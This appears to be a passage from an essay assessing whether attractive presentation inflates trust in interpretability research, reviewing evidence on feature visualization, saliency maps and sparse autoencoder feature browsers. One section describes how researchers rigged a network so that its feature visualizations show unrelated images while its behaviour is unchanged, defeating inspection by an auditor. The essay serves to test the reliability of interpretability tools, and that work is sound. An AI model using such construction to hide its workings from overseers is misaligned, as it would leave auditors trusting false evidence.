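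Whether people see one image or several can also affect the result. *Fooled By the Brain* (Schweitzer, Baker and Risko, 2013) found no brain-image bias in four experiments, but a bias appeared in a fifth, which let people compare brain images directly with other pictures of the same kind of data. People who see several versions side by side can hardly avoid noticing how they look, and may assume that the experimenter wants to hear about it. This is a reason for caution about Song and colleagues' rankings, because people compared six versions of one chart, while readers of an interpretability article see only one version of it.

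The finding that a graph makes a claim more persuasive even when it only repeats the text has also failed to replicate. In a 2016 experiment with about 60 participants, Tal and Wansink reported that adding such a graph to a description of a drug raised the share of readers who believed it worked from 68% to 97%. In 2018, Dragicevic and Jansen published four replications with 623 participants in total, in which text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. The chart may have slightly improved people's understanding of how well the drug worked. The same year, Cornell University, Wansink's employer, found that he had committed academic misconduct in his research, which is another reason not to rely on the original result.

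I think Lin and Thornton's result is the best available evidence that beauty can increase trust, but it doesn't settle by how much. McCabe and Castel's original brain-image study also looked convincing until other people repeated it. Lin and Thornton's claim covers far more images, which is in its favor. But only one of their four studies manipulated beauty, and that study most needs an independent replication.

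### Expert readers and reviewers

Almost all the participants in these experiments were members of the public or students. Researchers who read interpretability papers know far more about the subject, and there are some signs that such knowledge protects people. Weisberg and colleagues also tested neuroscience experts, who recognized that the added neuroscience was irrelevant and were not persuaded by it. In 2012, Kimmo Eriksson asked people with postgraduate degrees to judge research abstracts, some of which contained a meaningless equation. The equation improved the ratings overall, but not among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

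Both experiments suggest that attractive design sways people least when they understand the material. If so, interpretability researchers reading a paper on a method they use themselves are probably less susceptible than policymakers, journalists, or machine-learning researchers from other specialties. General skill at reading charts didn't seem to help. Song and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants' scores on a short test of that skill and how credible they found the charts.

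Expertise in a subject may not protect people from every effect of appearance, either. Experts can check whether an equation is relevant, but good typography has no content to check, and it might influence a busy reviewer's general impression of how careful the authors were.

The best-known evidence about reviewers comes from "Deep Paper Gestalt" (2018), by the computer vision researcher Jia-Bin Huang. Huang trained a neural network to tell good papers from bad ones from images of their pages, without reading the text. Huang reports that the network could reject half of the bad papers while wrongly rejecting only 0.4% of the good ones. The good papers came from the main program of major computer vision conferences, and the bad ones from the workshops held alongside them. The network therefore learned to distinguish conference papers from workshop papers, rather than accepted submissions from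 rejected ones. Workshop papers are often shorter or report unfinished work, which a network can detect from page images.

Even a network that predicted reviewers' decisions perfectly wouldn't show that appearance had influenced them. Suppose reviewers ignore appearance and judge 100 papers with strong results and 100 with weak ones, accepting 60% of the strong papers and 20% of the weak. Authors with strong results have more to put in their figures and more reason to spend time on them, so 80 of the strong papers look attractive, compared with 30 of the weak ones.

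| Papers | Strong results | Weak results | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 80 | 30 | 48 + 6 = 54 | 49% |
| Plain | 20 | 70 | 12 + 14 = 26 | 29% |

In this invented example, attractive papers are much more likely to be accepted, so a network could learn to predict acceptance from appearance. But making a plain paper attractive without changing its results would not improve its chance of acceptance.

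Lin and Thornton also found that scientific papers with more beautiful graphs tended to have more citations, according to Notes on Persuasion. Researchers may cite attractive papers more readily, but the correlation could also arise because well-funded groups produce both better graphs and more widely cited results.

To separate these explanations, a conference would have to randomly assign reviewers to one of two layouts of the same paper. That would be awkward to arrange, because one version might be accepted and the other rejected. Researchers could avoid this problem by running the experiment outside a real conference, but reviewers might take less care if their reviews didn't affect acceptance.

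### An experiment on interpretability articles

An experiment on interpretability readers would need to vary evidence and presentation separately. Using claims that later research supported or overturned, as suggested in an earlier section, would be realistic, but the claims would differ in subject and plausibility as well as in truth. A two-by-two design avoids this problem by keeping the claim the same and varying the evidence and presentation.

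The researchers would start with a claim, such as that a model answers a certain kind of question in two steps. The strong version of the article would report how many prompts were tried and compare the effect of suppressing the relevant features with the effect of suppressing random ones. The weak version would give a few chosen examples and no comparison. Each version would appear both as a plain document and as a polished web article, and the two should contain the same words and results. If an interactive figure let readers look through 50 examples, the plain document would need those 50 examples in an appendix. Otherwise the polished article would contain more evidence as well as look better.

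Each participant would read one article, without authors' names, and estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that an independent team would confirm the claim. A few factual questions at the end would test whether they had understood the article. The researchers would need to use unpublished results, because people in the field would recognize famous ones.

The average ratings could come out in several ways. All the numbers here are invented.

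| Possible result | Strong, plain | Strong, polished | Weak, plain | Weak, polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish makes no difference | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Polish raises belief whatever the evidence | 60 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Polish helps readers judge the evidence | 60 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Polish hides weak evidence | 60 | 65 | 40 | 60 |

Researchers could summarize each row with two numbers. The first is the average increase in belief from polish, which is 0, 10, 0 and 12.5 points in the four rows. The second is the gap in belief between strong and weak evidence, which is 20 points for the plain articles in every row and 20, 20, 40 and 5 points for the polished ones. If Olah and Carter's case for good explanation is right, polish should widen the gap. If the critics are right, polish should raise average belief and, in the strongest form of their case, also narrow the gap.

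The result in the second row alone wouldn't show that readers trust polish too much. Polished articles may be somewhat more reliable outside the experiment, and readers wouldn't know that the experimenter had assigned polish at random. The result in the fourth row would be much harder to excuse, because readers would have the evidence in front of them and the look of the page would still make them worse at telling strong evidence from weak.

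The experiment would need a lot of people. Suppose that individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people reading each of the four articles would have to be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² = 196,

or 784 in total. Detecting a 5-point change in the gap would take four times as many, about 3,100, because the gap compares four averages that are each uncertain. A survey company could find that many members of the public.

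The field of interpretability is too small to supply that many researchers. Even with 200, the experiment could reliably detect only an average effect of at least about 10 points or a change in the gap of at least about 20. Having each participant read articles on several claims, seeing one version of each, would make better use of a small group. But Schweitzer and colleagues' fifth experiment suggests that people pay more attention to appearance once they have something to compare, so each participant's first rating should also be analyzed separately.

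The experiment would still be worth running with both groups. If polish affected the public but not researchers, the main danger would be in how interpretability results reach policymakers and the press. If it affected researchers too, it could influence which results they build on and whom they hire.

With enough participants from the public, the experimenters could also put a well-known lab's name on half of the articles and an unknown person's name on the rest. If Lin and Thornton are right that beauty increases trust by making the author seem competent, polish should increase trust more for the unknown author.

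## Did the striking images of feature visualization hold up?

Nobody has run that experiment on interpretability readers, but the well-known case of feature visualization gives some idea of how far compelling pictures can be trusted. The method produced many of the field's most admired images, and other researchers later tested them. Its best-known version appeared in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which Distill published after review by three anonymous referees.

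Feature visualization images might reflect something real inside a network without helping anyone predict its behavior. Even if the images are partly accurate, their appeal might lead readers to believe more than the evidence shows. Researchers have directly tested the images' accuracy and usefulness for prediction, but not whether their appeal misleads people.

### How the images are made

The researcher first picks a target, which can be a single neuron, a class such as "feather", or a channel (one detector applied at every position in the image). Most of the images in the article show channels. The researcher then tries to find the image *x* that maximizes the target's activation, *s*(*x*).

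No computer can try every image, so the search starts from random noise and improves it in small steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule for each step as

*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*s*/∂*x*.

The derivative shows how changing each pixel would affect the activation, and *η* sets the step size. Each step changes only the image, not the network.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that this simple version produces noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the network still responds to strongly. They therefore add regularization, or constraints that favor more natural images. One common form subtracts a penalty, so the search maximizes *s*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*), where *R*(*x*) is large for images with some unwanted property and *λ* sets the penalty's weight.

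The choice of penalty can change the picture a lot. In an invented example, an image has two neighboring pixels with brightness *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and a unit's activation is 2*a* − *b*. Without a penalty, the best image is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a sharp edge. Subtracting *λ*(*a* − *b*)² from the activation discourages contrast between neighbors. With *λ* = 1, the best image has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. With *λ* = 5, *b* rises to 0.9 and the edge has almost vanished, although the unit is the same.

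The article's own method mostly used other constraints. Before each of 2,560 steps, the program shifted the image by a few pixels, resized it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees, which tended to remove patterns that worked only in one exact position. It also adjusted the image as a combination of waves instead of separate pixels, which reduced fine-grained noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether using waves only sped up the search or also led to different images.

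They acknowledged that weak constraints leave noise, while strong ones give realistic pictures whose realism may come from the constraint. In *Feature Visualization*, an undated critique, Explainable Intelligent Systems objects that researchers repeatedly adjusted the method to make its images easier for people to understand. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) put the objection mathematically in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Subtracting the penalty *λR*(*x*) is equivalent to assuming in advance that an image's probability is proportional to exp(−*λR*(*x*)), so the result mixes what the unit detects with what the researcher assumed.

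Some assumption about what natural images look like is reasonable, because these networks process photographs and people want to know how they respond to photographs. But the visualizations then look natural partly because of the method, and to that extent their natural look isn't evidence of structure in the network.

The choice of images also affects what readers conclude about a unit. One unit's image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated a more varied set of images, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. It even responded to a photograph of a spoon with similar color and texture. The article labels some of its examples as hand-picked, but it also links to an appendix with images for every channel, so readers can look beyond the selection.

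### Photographs as the rival explanation

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert considered the simpler alternative of searching a dataset for photographs that strongly activate a unit. They argued that optimized images have an advantage because they separate "the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". For example, photographs of dogs' eyes usually include the rest of the dog, so they may not show which part the unit responds to.

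Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared how well natural images and feature visualizations help people predict what activates a unit. They showed people reference images for a unit in the network that the Distill article had studied, then two new photographs, one that activated the unit strongly and one that did not. People had to pick the strongly activating photograph, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

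In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82% with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to chance without any reference images. With photographs, participants were also more confident and reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The synthetic images were clearly informative, but less so than the photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline.

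In a second experiment with 23 people, both experts and laypeople again did better with photographs than with synthetic images. With nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating references, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. With only one strongly activating reference, it was 73% and 64%.

The photographs had an advantage that may seem unfair, since people were matching them to other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because researchers mostly want to explain how networks handle natural images. That is a good answer for a user of the network, but it is less conclusive about whether a synthetic image captures what a unit detects, because people may find it harder to compare a strange-looking picture with a photograph.

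The researchers also checked whether the units that the Distill article presented as easy to interpret were typical. People did slightly better on these units than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not statistically significant for either kind of image. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect, but the choice of units doesn't seem to explain most of the images' success.

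### Which part of the picture matters?

Someone could pass that test by noticing a general resemblance. If the reference images look furry and only one of the new photographs contains a dog, they can pick it without knowing whether the unit responds to fur, ears or eyes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task to test the claim about causes.

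The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square covered the part where it reduced the activation most, and the other covered the part where it reduced the activation least. Online participants, in five groups of 50, had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. Four groups saw nine reference images, of a different kind for each group: synthetic images, natural images, a mixture of both, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no reference images.

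The table shows the main results of both studies. The last column assumes that people knew some answers and guessed the rest. If they knew a share *k*, their accuracy would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* is twice the accuracy minus 1. This is only a rough way to compare the scores.

| Task | Reference images | Accuracy | Share of answers known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two different photographs | Synthetic | 82% | 64% |
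| Choose between two different photographs | Natural | 92% | 84% |
| Choose between two covered copies | None | 60% | 20% |
| Choose between two covered copies | Synthetic | 67% | 34% |
| Choose between two covered copies | Other aids, including natural | 66–67% | 32–34% |

The synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the other aids. Someone who knew nothing about the unit would have scored about 63% by picking the copy in which the main object was less hidden. The two lead authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

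Part of the difficulty came from the task. The squares had a fixed size and might not exactly cover the part that mattered, and people tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. The images may therefore contain causal information that people couldn't use. Zimmermann and colleagues did show that viewing the images gave people no advantage over viewing ordinary photographs, though the 2017 article had led readers to expect one.

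### A donut in place of a feather

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network in which a unit's image was completely unrelated to what the unit normally does.

They began with a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to donuts. They added a classifier *E* that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images from the visualization process. This was an easy distinction to learn because the process starts from noise, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. They then wired up a new unit *A* that works as follows, where *k* is a very large number:

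*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*)

*C* = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

*A* = *B* + *C*

On a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is 0 and *A* behaves like the feather unit. During visualization, *E* is 0, so *C* is 0 and *A* behaves like the donut unit. Anyone who visualized *A* would see a donut, although *A* ignores donuts in photographs. The researchers replaced the images for a whole layer in this way, and even made a unit's image show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy at classifying photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

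Visualizations usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers could achieve a similar result without a classifier. They added units that were inactive on photographs but became active at these extreme levels. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

Both networks were deliberately rigged. They show that an auditor shouldn't rely on these images when the company that supplied the model has a reason to hide something, but they don't show that images of ordinary networks are misleading.

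Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary network. They visualized its output classes, fed the images back in and compared each layer's activations with those from photographs. A score of 1 meant that an image was as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs were to one another, and 0 meant that it was no more similar than photographs of other classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. A synthetic image could therefore activate the "cat" output even though its activations in most earlier layers had little in common with those from cat photographs.

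They conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This is strong evidence against reading a class image as a guide to the whole network. It is weaker evidence about images of units in the early and middle layers, which the experiment did not visualize. The researchers chose the last layer because they already knew what its units were supposed to detect.

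Their theoretical result applies more widely. Without strong assumptions about a unit, someone who knows only its highest and lowest activations, and which images produce them, can't guarantee a more accurate prediction for other images than the midpoint of those two activations. If activations run from 0 to 1, the guess is 0.5 and the error can be as large as 0.5.

The inputs that activate a unit most and least don't determine how it responds to other inputs. For example, two units' activations could both rise from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, with one staying near 0 until just before the end and the other jumping to nearly 1 just after the start. Their highest and lowest points are identical, but at *x* = 0.5 one is almost off and the other is almost fully on. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem remains even when we know the unit belongs to a neural network.

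The proof concerns the worst case, so it rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that the images usually mislead about real units. People in the first human study did much better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues call the images useful and recommend them for exploring a network rather than confirming a claim about it. They also advise researchers to combine the images with other methods, as Olah and colleagues had.

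Zimmermann, Geirhos and Wieland Brendel worked on both human studies and this paper, so the three are not independent. The papers use quite different methods, however, and the researchers released the code for all of them.

### Saliency maps after the network has forgotten everything

Saliency maps are an even clearer example of images that looked more informative than they were. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized the network's layers in turn, working back from the last. Leavitt and Morcos later used this test as a warning.

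The methods gave different results:

- Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost unchanged maps even after the researchers had randomized the whole network.
- Two simpler relatives, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed because their maps changed substantially.
- Two others, gradient × input and integrated gradients, gave maps that still looked similar, although the numbers behind them had changed a great deal.

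In the last case, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. The formula for gradient × input explains why. It gives each pixel a score of *x*<sub>i</sub> ∂*S*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub>, where *S* is the network's output for a class, so a pixel with a value of zero gets a score of zero whatever the network has learned. For a white digit on a black background, the map can only highlight the digit, so it looks sensible even when the network has learned nothing.

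Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images of digits with randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorized their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. They warn that if a map for a medical scan stays the same when the network is trained on shuffled diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

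*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the kind of images used. It describes tasks in which each image contains several objects but only one determines the right answer. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a randomized network. The original failures still show that a plausible map is poor evidence by itself, but they don't prove that the method is useless for every task.

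Other researchers used the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier and reports that randomizing the network changed the saliency maps considerably.

### The curve detectors

The best evidence for feature visualization comes from the Distill team's work on curve detectors, because the team checked the images in many other ways. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons whose images all showed curves. They wanted to persuade skeptics that at least these neurons detected what they seemed to detect.

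The images alone could not rule out that a neuron responded to something that often appears with curves, or that it had a second function at lower activations. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of these neurons showed clocks, so someone who saw only those photographs might have called it a clock detector.

Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated a curve-detecting neuron. The strongest activations came overwhelmingly from curves in the neuron's preferred orientation. Weak activations were far more common and harder to interpret. When the team weighted each activation level by how often it occurred, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation.

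The other 45% came from photographs labeled as having no curve, or one facing the wrong way. The team thought much of this was labeling error, and found subtle curves in many of the photographs by visualizing what had activated the neuron. Their explanation is plausible, but the check relies partly on feature visualization, so it isn't fully independent.

The team's drawings are more convincing because they didn't depend on labels or on optimized images. Simple drawn curves raised activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing the curves' color or brightness made little difference. Angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the team rounded the corners.

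The drawings also showed that tiny changes in a curve's orientation or radius could dramatically change a neuron's activation, a weakness the attractive images did not show. Cammarata and colleagues, who reported this, described the detectors as fragile.

*Curve Circuits* (2021), by several of the same researchers, followed up on the hand-set weights described in *Zoom In*. Its artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the original neurons did, across a range of sizes and orientations.

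In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024), an outside researcher, applied a newer tool, sparse autoencoders, to the same network. The autoencoders recovered features that closely matched the known curve detectors, along with new ones for orientations that no single neuron had covered. One neuron that responded to curves in two directions split mainly into two separate curve features and a third that still combined both. The combined feature weakened as Gorton pushed for fewer active features, which suggests it was at least partly a product of the method.

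Gorton calls the paper a very early report, and it presents examples rather than a systematic survey. It still supports the claim that the network represents curves, but it corrects the idea that individual neurons are always the right units to study.

The images of curve detectors reflected something real, but the strongest evidence for this comes from drawings, hand-sorted photographs and a rebuilt circuit. Curves were also an unusually favorable case because they are easy to draw and measure. Cammarata and colleagues expected the ten neurons to take a week, but they took months. They say they understood the basics at first glance, but nobody has checked enough other neurons this thoroughly to know how often first impressions are right.

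### Better-looking images in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has confirmed some of the criticism and produced more recognizable images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generated images for the output classes of several networks and tested whether each network classified its own images correctly. ResNet50, a standard network, correctly classified only 21% of the images made with the 2017 article's method and 29% of those made with MACO, a 2023 refinement. Both methods are designed to increase the correct class's score.

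VITAL, a feature visualization method, adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers are distributed similarly to those of reference photographs. ResNet50 classified 99.9% of these images correctly. In a study, 58 participants rated them as better matches for the intended class or reference photographs, and described them more accurately in their own words.

However, a recognizable image isn't necessarily a better explanation. VITAL uses photographs labeled as dogs to visualize the class "dog", so we would expect the result to look like a dog. The user study showed that people could recognize what the image was meant to represent, but it did not test whether they could predict what the network would do with a new or altered photograph.

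Zhou and colleagues tried to control the balance between realism and activation more explicitly. They generate images with probability proportional to

*p*(*x*) exp(*βs*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is how likely an image is under a model trained on photographs, and *β* sets how much the feature's activation matters. At *β* = 0 the method would produce ordinary-looking images with no regard for the feature. With *β* = 1, raising the activation by one unit makes an image about 2.7 times as likely to appear.

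Researchers compared feature visualization methods on 100 features from the vision model DINOv3, after adjusting each method to reach similar activation levels. Four people who didn't know which method had made the images rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set showed a shared concept. The new method averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO. The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for the new method.

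These results suggest that older images looked strange partly because of the methods used to make them, since more natural images can activate the same features about as strongly. But the image-generating model may also have made the concepts look clearer than they are in the network. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it could favor natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns the network relies on. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert raised the same concern about learned constraints in 2017.

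Neither paper's main user study compared the new images with photographs, although photographs had outperformed synthetic images in 2020. There is good evidence that the newer methods' images are easier to recognize, but not yet that they help people predict a network's behavior better than photographs do.

### What the images led readers to believe

The tests suggest that at least some researchers expected too much of feature visualization. Borowski and colleagues were surprised when their baseline of photographs outperformed the visualizations. Zimmermann and colleagues described their result as contrary to a widespread intuition in the field. Geirhos and colleagues collected claims from earlier papers that the method would help people understand what a network is "really looking for".

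But those expectations may have come more from the words than the pictures. The claim that optimized images separate causes from correlations was made in the text, and readers could have accepted it because they trusted the authors or found the reasoning sensible. The images did not appeal to everyone, either. When Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive they found some of them, opinions varied widely and were neutral on average. A few people said the images were exhausting to interpret.

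Researchers could use the human studies to directly test whether appealing images make readers overconfident. They could give people who don't know the later results either the original 2017 article or a plain version with fewer and less striking images. They could then describe the two prediction tasks and ask readers to estimate how accurate people would be with synthetic images and with photographs. Since the real scores are known, comparing them with the estimates would show whether the more attractive version led readers to overestimate what the method could do.

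## What can a reader check in an interactive article?

Borowski, Geirhos and their colleagues could test feature visualization because anyone could download the networks behind the images. People who only read an interactive article can check less. Some figures replay one finished result. Others let readers browse the authors' saved data, rerun their code, or try new inputs on the model. These figures can look equally polished, but they let readers find very different mistakes.

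### Four levels of access

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" offered two of these levels, with its Labrador diagram and the code notebooks behind it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published a browser covering every feature they found in a small language model. The software library *circuit-tracer* lets outsiders build attribution graphs for models with public parameters.

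| What a reader can do | Example | A mistake the reader could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a finished result | The Labrador diagram | The text claims more than the figure supports |
| Browse saved data | The feature browser by Bricken and colleagues | The printed examples are not typical |
| Run the authors' code | The notebooks behind the Labrador diagram | The calculation contains an error |
| Test the model | *circuit-tracer* on an open model | The explanation fails on new inputs |

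Gabriel Goh's Distill article on momentum belongs in the bottom row because its sliders change the calculation itself. Goh could offer this because the article is about a few equations that run easily in a web page. A commercial language model is far too big to run this way, and its owner usually keeps its parameters secret.

A plain PDF that links to the model and the data gives readers more to test than a beautiful website that links to neither. When an article does include these links, good design can still help by making the data easier to search and checking less tedious.

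### Why the top examples mislead

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model, analyzing a part of it that has 512 neurons. The sparse autoencoder they examined most closely had 4,096 features. For each feature, the browser shows passages of text that activate it, the words it makes more likely to come next, and how the model's predictions change when the researchers switch the feature off.

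People usually label a feature by reading the few passages that activate it most strongly. If a feature is active in 100,000 passages, the top 20 are 0.02% of them and the least typical. Bricken and colleagues wrote that their earlier work had relied too much on such examples. Many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to have one clear meaning when people look only at their strongest activations.

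The choice of text causes a separate problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) chose a neuron in the final layer of an older language model and read the sentences that activated it most. The sentences seemed to share a clear pattern, but the pattern could be illusory. They attributed this partly to the geometry of the model's internal activity and partly to the limits of any collection of text, which covers only a small share of the sentences people could write.

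Suppose a neuron responds equally to dates and song titles. In a set of history articles, its top 20 examples would all be dates, and in a set of music reviews, they would all be song titles. A reader who browsed only one set would confidently give the neuron an incomplete label, however well the interactive tool worked. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend using several datasets.

To deal with weak activations, Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal bands and sampled from each. One of their features responds to Arabic script, which is easy to identify automatically. Arabic made up 98% of the text when the feature's activation was above 5, but only 25% when it was barely active.

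Three out of four of the feature's weakest activations were on text other than Arabic, which a reader could not have learned from the top examples. But Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training text, so even the weakest activations fell on it about 190 times as often as they would by chance. The label "Arabic script" describes well what the feature mostly does, but it is unreliable for deciding whether a given passage is Arabic.

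Adam Jermyn, a co-author, also scored 412 activation bands from 162 features and neurons by hand, without knowing which bands came from features and which from neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered bands scoring above 8 quite interpretable. Jermyn had an interest in the result and the sample was small, but Bricken and colleagues invited readers to sort the browser at random and repeat the exercise.

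Samples of a feature's activations can't show where it failed to activate. In some random passages, the Arabic feature was inactive on the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different Arabic feature was active instead. To find such gaps, a reader has to start from a passage and see which features are active in it. The team provided a second display for this, but it covered only 25 texts.

### Labels on a commercial model

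*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used a similar display for Claude 3 Sonnet, with autoencoders of up to 34 million features. By default, the article shows a few passages from each feature's top 20, which are the most flattering part of the evidence. Readers can click on the feature's number to see a larger random sample.

The random samples matter even for the paper's most famous feature, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones are on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Another feature responds strongly to tunnels, ferries and railway lines, but also weakly to some mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

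Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations consistently matched their labels, and weak ones matched less well. The researchers disclosed that they had picked these four features because their meanings were straightforward. In a separate test on random samples, features were much easier to interpret than neurons.

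Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak matches, including that a weak activation might represent the model's uncertainty or that the label might be slightly wrong. They worry less about weak activations because strong ones affect the model's behavior most. In a one-layer model, that larger effect follows almost directly from the mathematics, but Bricken and colleagues had conceded that for larger models the argument rests on conjecture and rules of thumb.

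The best evidence for a label came from text the researchers wrote themselves. One feature activated when a line of Python code misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It also activated on the same error in two other programming languages but not in an English sentence, which ruled out both a Python-specific detector and a general typo detector. It then activated on division by zero, which involves no typo. The team concluded that the feature represents many kinds of errors in code.

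They also forced the feature on while the model was reading correct code, and the model invented an error message. When they set the feature to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model wrote the output that correct code would have produced. These tests are much better evidence for the label than a list of coherent passages, because each could have shown the label to be wrong.

Readers can follow these tests but can't run new ones. A reader who wonders whether the feature would respond to a misspelled word in a programmer's comment may not find one in the saved examples, and only Anthropic can run the model. The company also withheld some details, including the model's size and the units on some plots, for safety and commercial reasons.

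### Coherent features from a random network

Some of the coherence in a browser of thousands of features comes from the text, though readers will naturally credit the model with having learned all of it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on versions of the same models that had random parameters and so had learned nothing useful about language.

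The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model write an explanation of each feature. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether the right words were marked in a set of passages. Features from trained and random models often got similar scores, especially in the larger models, which had up to 6.9 billion parameters. In a control that gave every word a new random code each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

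The control suggests that the coherence comes from the input codes for words. Most of the random models still gave the word "bridge" the same input code every time, and the random layers could preserve enough of that code for an autoencoder to pick it out. A feature that activates only on "bridge" is easy to explain, so it gets a high score.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features there stand for more abstract ideas. In random models it tended to stay lower. The trained models' features were more complex, but the explanation scores did not reflect this.

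Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run the same analysis on a random model, though they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from a trained one. Bricken and colleagues had already done this by shuffling the parameters of their one-layer model. The resulting features mostly responded to single words, and the team couldn't make much sense of the rest. It published those features too, so readers could compare the two sets. A browser with a control like this is much more useful than one without, because a reader can see differences in kind that an average score doesn't show.

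Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder. They held some of its parameters at or close to randomly chosen values and trained the rest as usual. These autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones on four standard measures.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
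| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These autoencoders were only partly random. In one version, training could move each feature's direction away from its random starting point until the cosine similarity between the two fell to 0.8. Since 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, training could determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the measures than against the features.

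Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic version of the test, three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, the most frequent ones. Someone browsing the output could not tell what was missing.

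### From a full graph to a drawn figure

Attribution graphs add more steps between the model and the reader. The stand-in model in the Dallas example is approximate, so Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make its output match the real model's on that prompt. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes". If much of the influence comes from error nodes, a reader can tell that the features leave much of the answer unexplained.

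The method then estimates the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input word on later features and on the possible answers. To decide what to keep, the pruning algorithm ignores whether each effect is positive or negative and rescales the effects arriving at each node so that they add up to 1. If the matrix *A* holds these shares, the total influence through routes of every length is

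*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" gets 0.5 of its input from a "Texas" feature, 0.4 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.1 from a feature that marks the sentence as a statement of fact. If the "Texas" feature gets 0.9 of its input from the word "Dallas", then "Dallas" has an influence of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 on the answer through that feature. The algorithm would remove the "statement of fact" feature first, because its influence is only 0.1.

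Readers can partly check the next step, in which a researcher groups features by hand into boxes such as "Texas". In the interactive version, they can open a feature, read the passages that activate it and decide whether it belongs in its box. They can also look for influential features that the drawing omits.

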